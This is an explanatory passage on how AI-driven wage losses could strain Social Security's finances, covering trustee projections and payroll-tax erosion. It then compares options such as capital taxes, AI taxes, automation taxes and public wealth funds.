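Social Security's finances leave little room to expand benefits in response to AI job losses. The Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) projects that the retirement fund will run out in the fourth quarter of 2032, after which its income would cover only 78 percent of benefits. The disability fund is projected to stay solvent for at least 75 years. If Congress allowed the two funds to share money, they would last until 2034.

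Income would then cover about 83 percent of costs, falling to 65 percent by 2100. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Social Security Outlook, June 2026* (2026) also projects a large shortfall, with income covering 86 percent of costs at first and 60 percent by 2100.

The long-term shortfall grew from 3.82 to 4.42 percent of taxable wages in the 2026 trustees' report, mainly because the trustees now expect fewer births. The 2025 deduction for older people also contributed, because it lowers the income tax pensioners pay on their benefits, and that tax goes to the trust funds.

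An immediate payroll tax increase from 12.4 to 16.65 percent would close Social Security's funding gap, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Social Security and the Vanishing Paycheck*. Also paying full pensions from age 62 would raise the rate to about 21 percent, and starting them at 55 would raise it to about 27 percent.

AI could widen Social Security's deficit by reducing wages. In 2025 the program's costs exceeded its income by $160 billion. If taxable wages had been 10 percent lower, the payroll tax would have raised $132 billion less, and the deficit would have been $292 billion. Existing pensions would not have fallen with wages, because they rise with prices.

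Future pensions would fall, however, because the benefit formula follows average wages. If the average wage dropped by 10 percent in the year a worker turned 60, that worker's pension would be 10 percent lower for life, so the $2,718 pension would become about $2,446. Social Security would therefore provide less support just as more people needed it.

ITIF (2026) disputes that AI will destroy the tax base. It calculates that labour's share of national income would have to fall from 57 to about 52 percent in a single year for total tax revenue to drop below its starting level. Such a fall would be far larger than any in the past, and economic growth would make up the lost revenue by the following year.

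That calculation is less reassuring for Social Security, which relies so heavily on wages. With the roughly 4 percent growth that ITIF assumes, labour income would stop growing if labour's share fell by only about 2.4 percentage points in a year, while Social Security's costs would still rise. But AI could raise wages by making workers more productive, and the 2026 trustees' report assumes slightly faster growth in productivity and real earnings than the previous one.

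The payroll tax base has already eroded somewhat for reasons other than AI. The Institute for New Economic Thinking reports that the tax covered about 90 percent of earnings in 1983 but only 83 percent in 2020, because high salaries grew faster than the ceiling on taxed wages. Employers also provide a larger share of compensation as health benefits, which aren't subject to the tax, according to the Center for Retirement Research (2026). The Center expects Social Security's cost to rise from 5.3 percent of national output to about 6.8 percent as the baby boomers retire. The country could afford that increase, but taxing wages may be the wrong way to pay for it.

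### Taxing AI or capital instead

Whether payroll taxes can keep funding Social Security depends on how much work AI takes over. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) model an economy that needs physical capital, such as computers and robots, and thinking, which people or AI can supply. As long as people remain necessary for some essential tasks, labour keeps a stable share of income in the long run, so there would still be wages to tax.

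If AI could do every essential task, labour's share of income would fall towards zero. The share going to AI software would eventually fall too, because companies can copy software onto any suitable machine. Most income would go to the owners of scarce computers and robots. A tax on the use of AI models might therefore raise plenty of money at first but become less useful than a tax on physical capital. Growiec and colleagues favour either funding a UBI through capital taxes or giving everyone a share of capital. Their model doesn't predict when these changes would happen, and they warn that owners might move capital abroad to avoid the tax.

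Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a public wealth fund for AI. Alaska's fund holds $91 billion and will pay each eligible resident $1,200 in 2026, according to Fortune (2026). A national fund that paid out 5 percent of its value each year would need about $65 trillion to provide the $1,000-a-month UBI, more than the $60 trillion that Mills assumes all American companies together were worth in 2025. Full pensions from age 62 would need a fund of about $9.3 trillion.

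A tax on automation could also change how many jobs companies eliminate. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) points out that workers are also customers. Suppose ten competing firms can each save $70 by automating a task that costs $100 in wages. The displaced worker's lower spending costs the ten firms $35 in total sales, but the firm that automates bears only $3.50 of that. Each firm therefore automates more than is best for the ten as a group.

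In the model, a UBI doesn't solve this problem because people receive it whether or not a firm replaces them. A tax equal to the sales that other firms lose would solve it. By the model's logic, unemployment insurance also has an advantage over a UBI, because benefits paid only to displaced workers replace some of their lost spending, so each layoff does less damage to other firms. The model leaves out a lot, including how the government pays for those benefits, so it can't show which policy is better overall.

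Funding pensions from capital would weaken the link between what workers pay and what they receive. Congress faces a smaller version of this trade-off in deciding whether to raise the ceiling on taxed wages. The Institute for New Economic Thinking reports that raising the ceiling to cover 90 percent of earnings would close 28 percent of the long-term shortfall if high earners got no extra benefits, but 22 percent if they did. Paying those benefits would preserve the link but give up about a fifth of the savings.

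Political support might survive a somewhat looser link between the taxes workers pay and the benefits they receive. People affected by the 2025 Fairness Act felt they had earned more than the normal formula would have given them, and most Americans in the Maryland survey supported taxing wages above $400,000. A pension funded entirely by a tax on AI companies would be a bigger change, because workers could no longer say that their own taxes had paid for it.

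Swiss voters enlarged their state pension in 2024 even though a federal subsidy covers 20.2 percent of its spending. The same share of Social Security's 2025 costs would have been about $325 billion. A tax on capital or AI that raised this much could have closed the program's $160 billion shortfall that year and covered about a third of the cost of full pensions from age 62.
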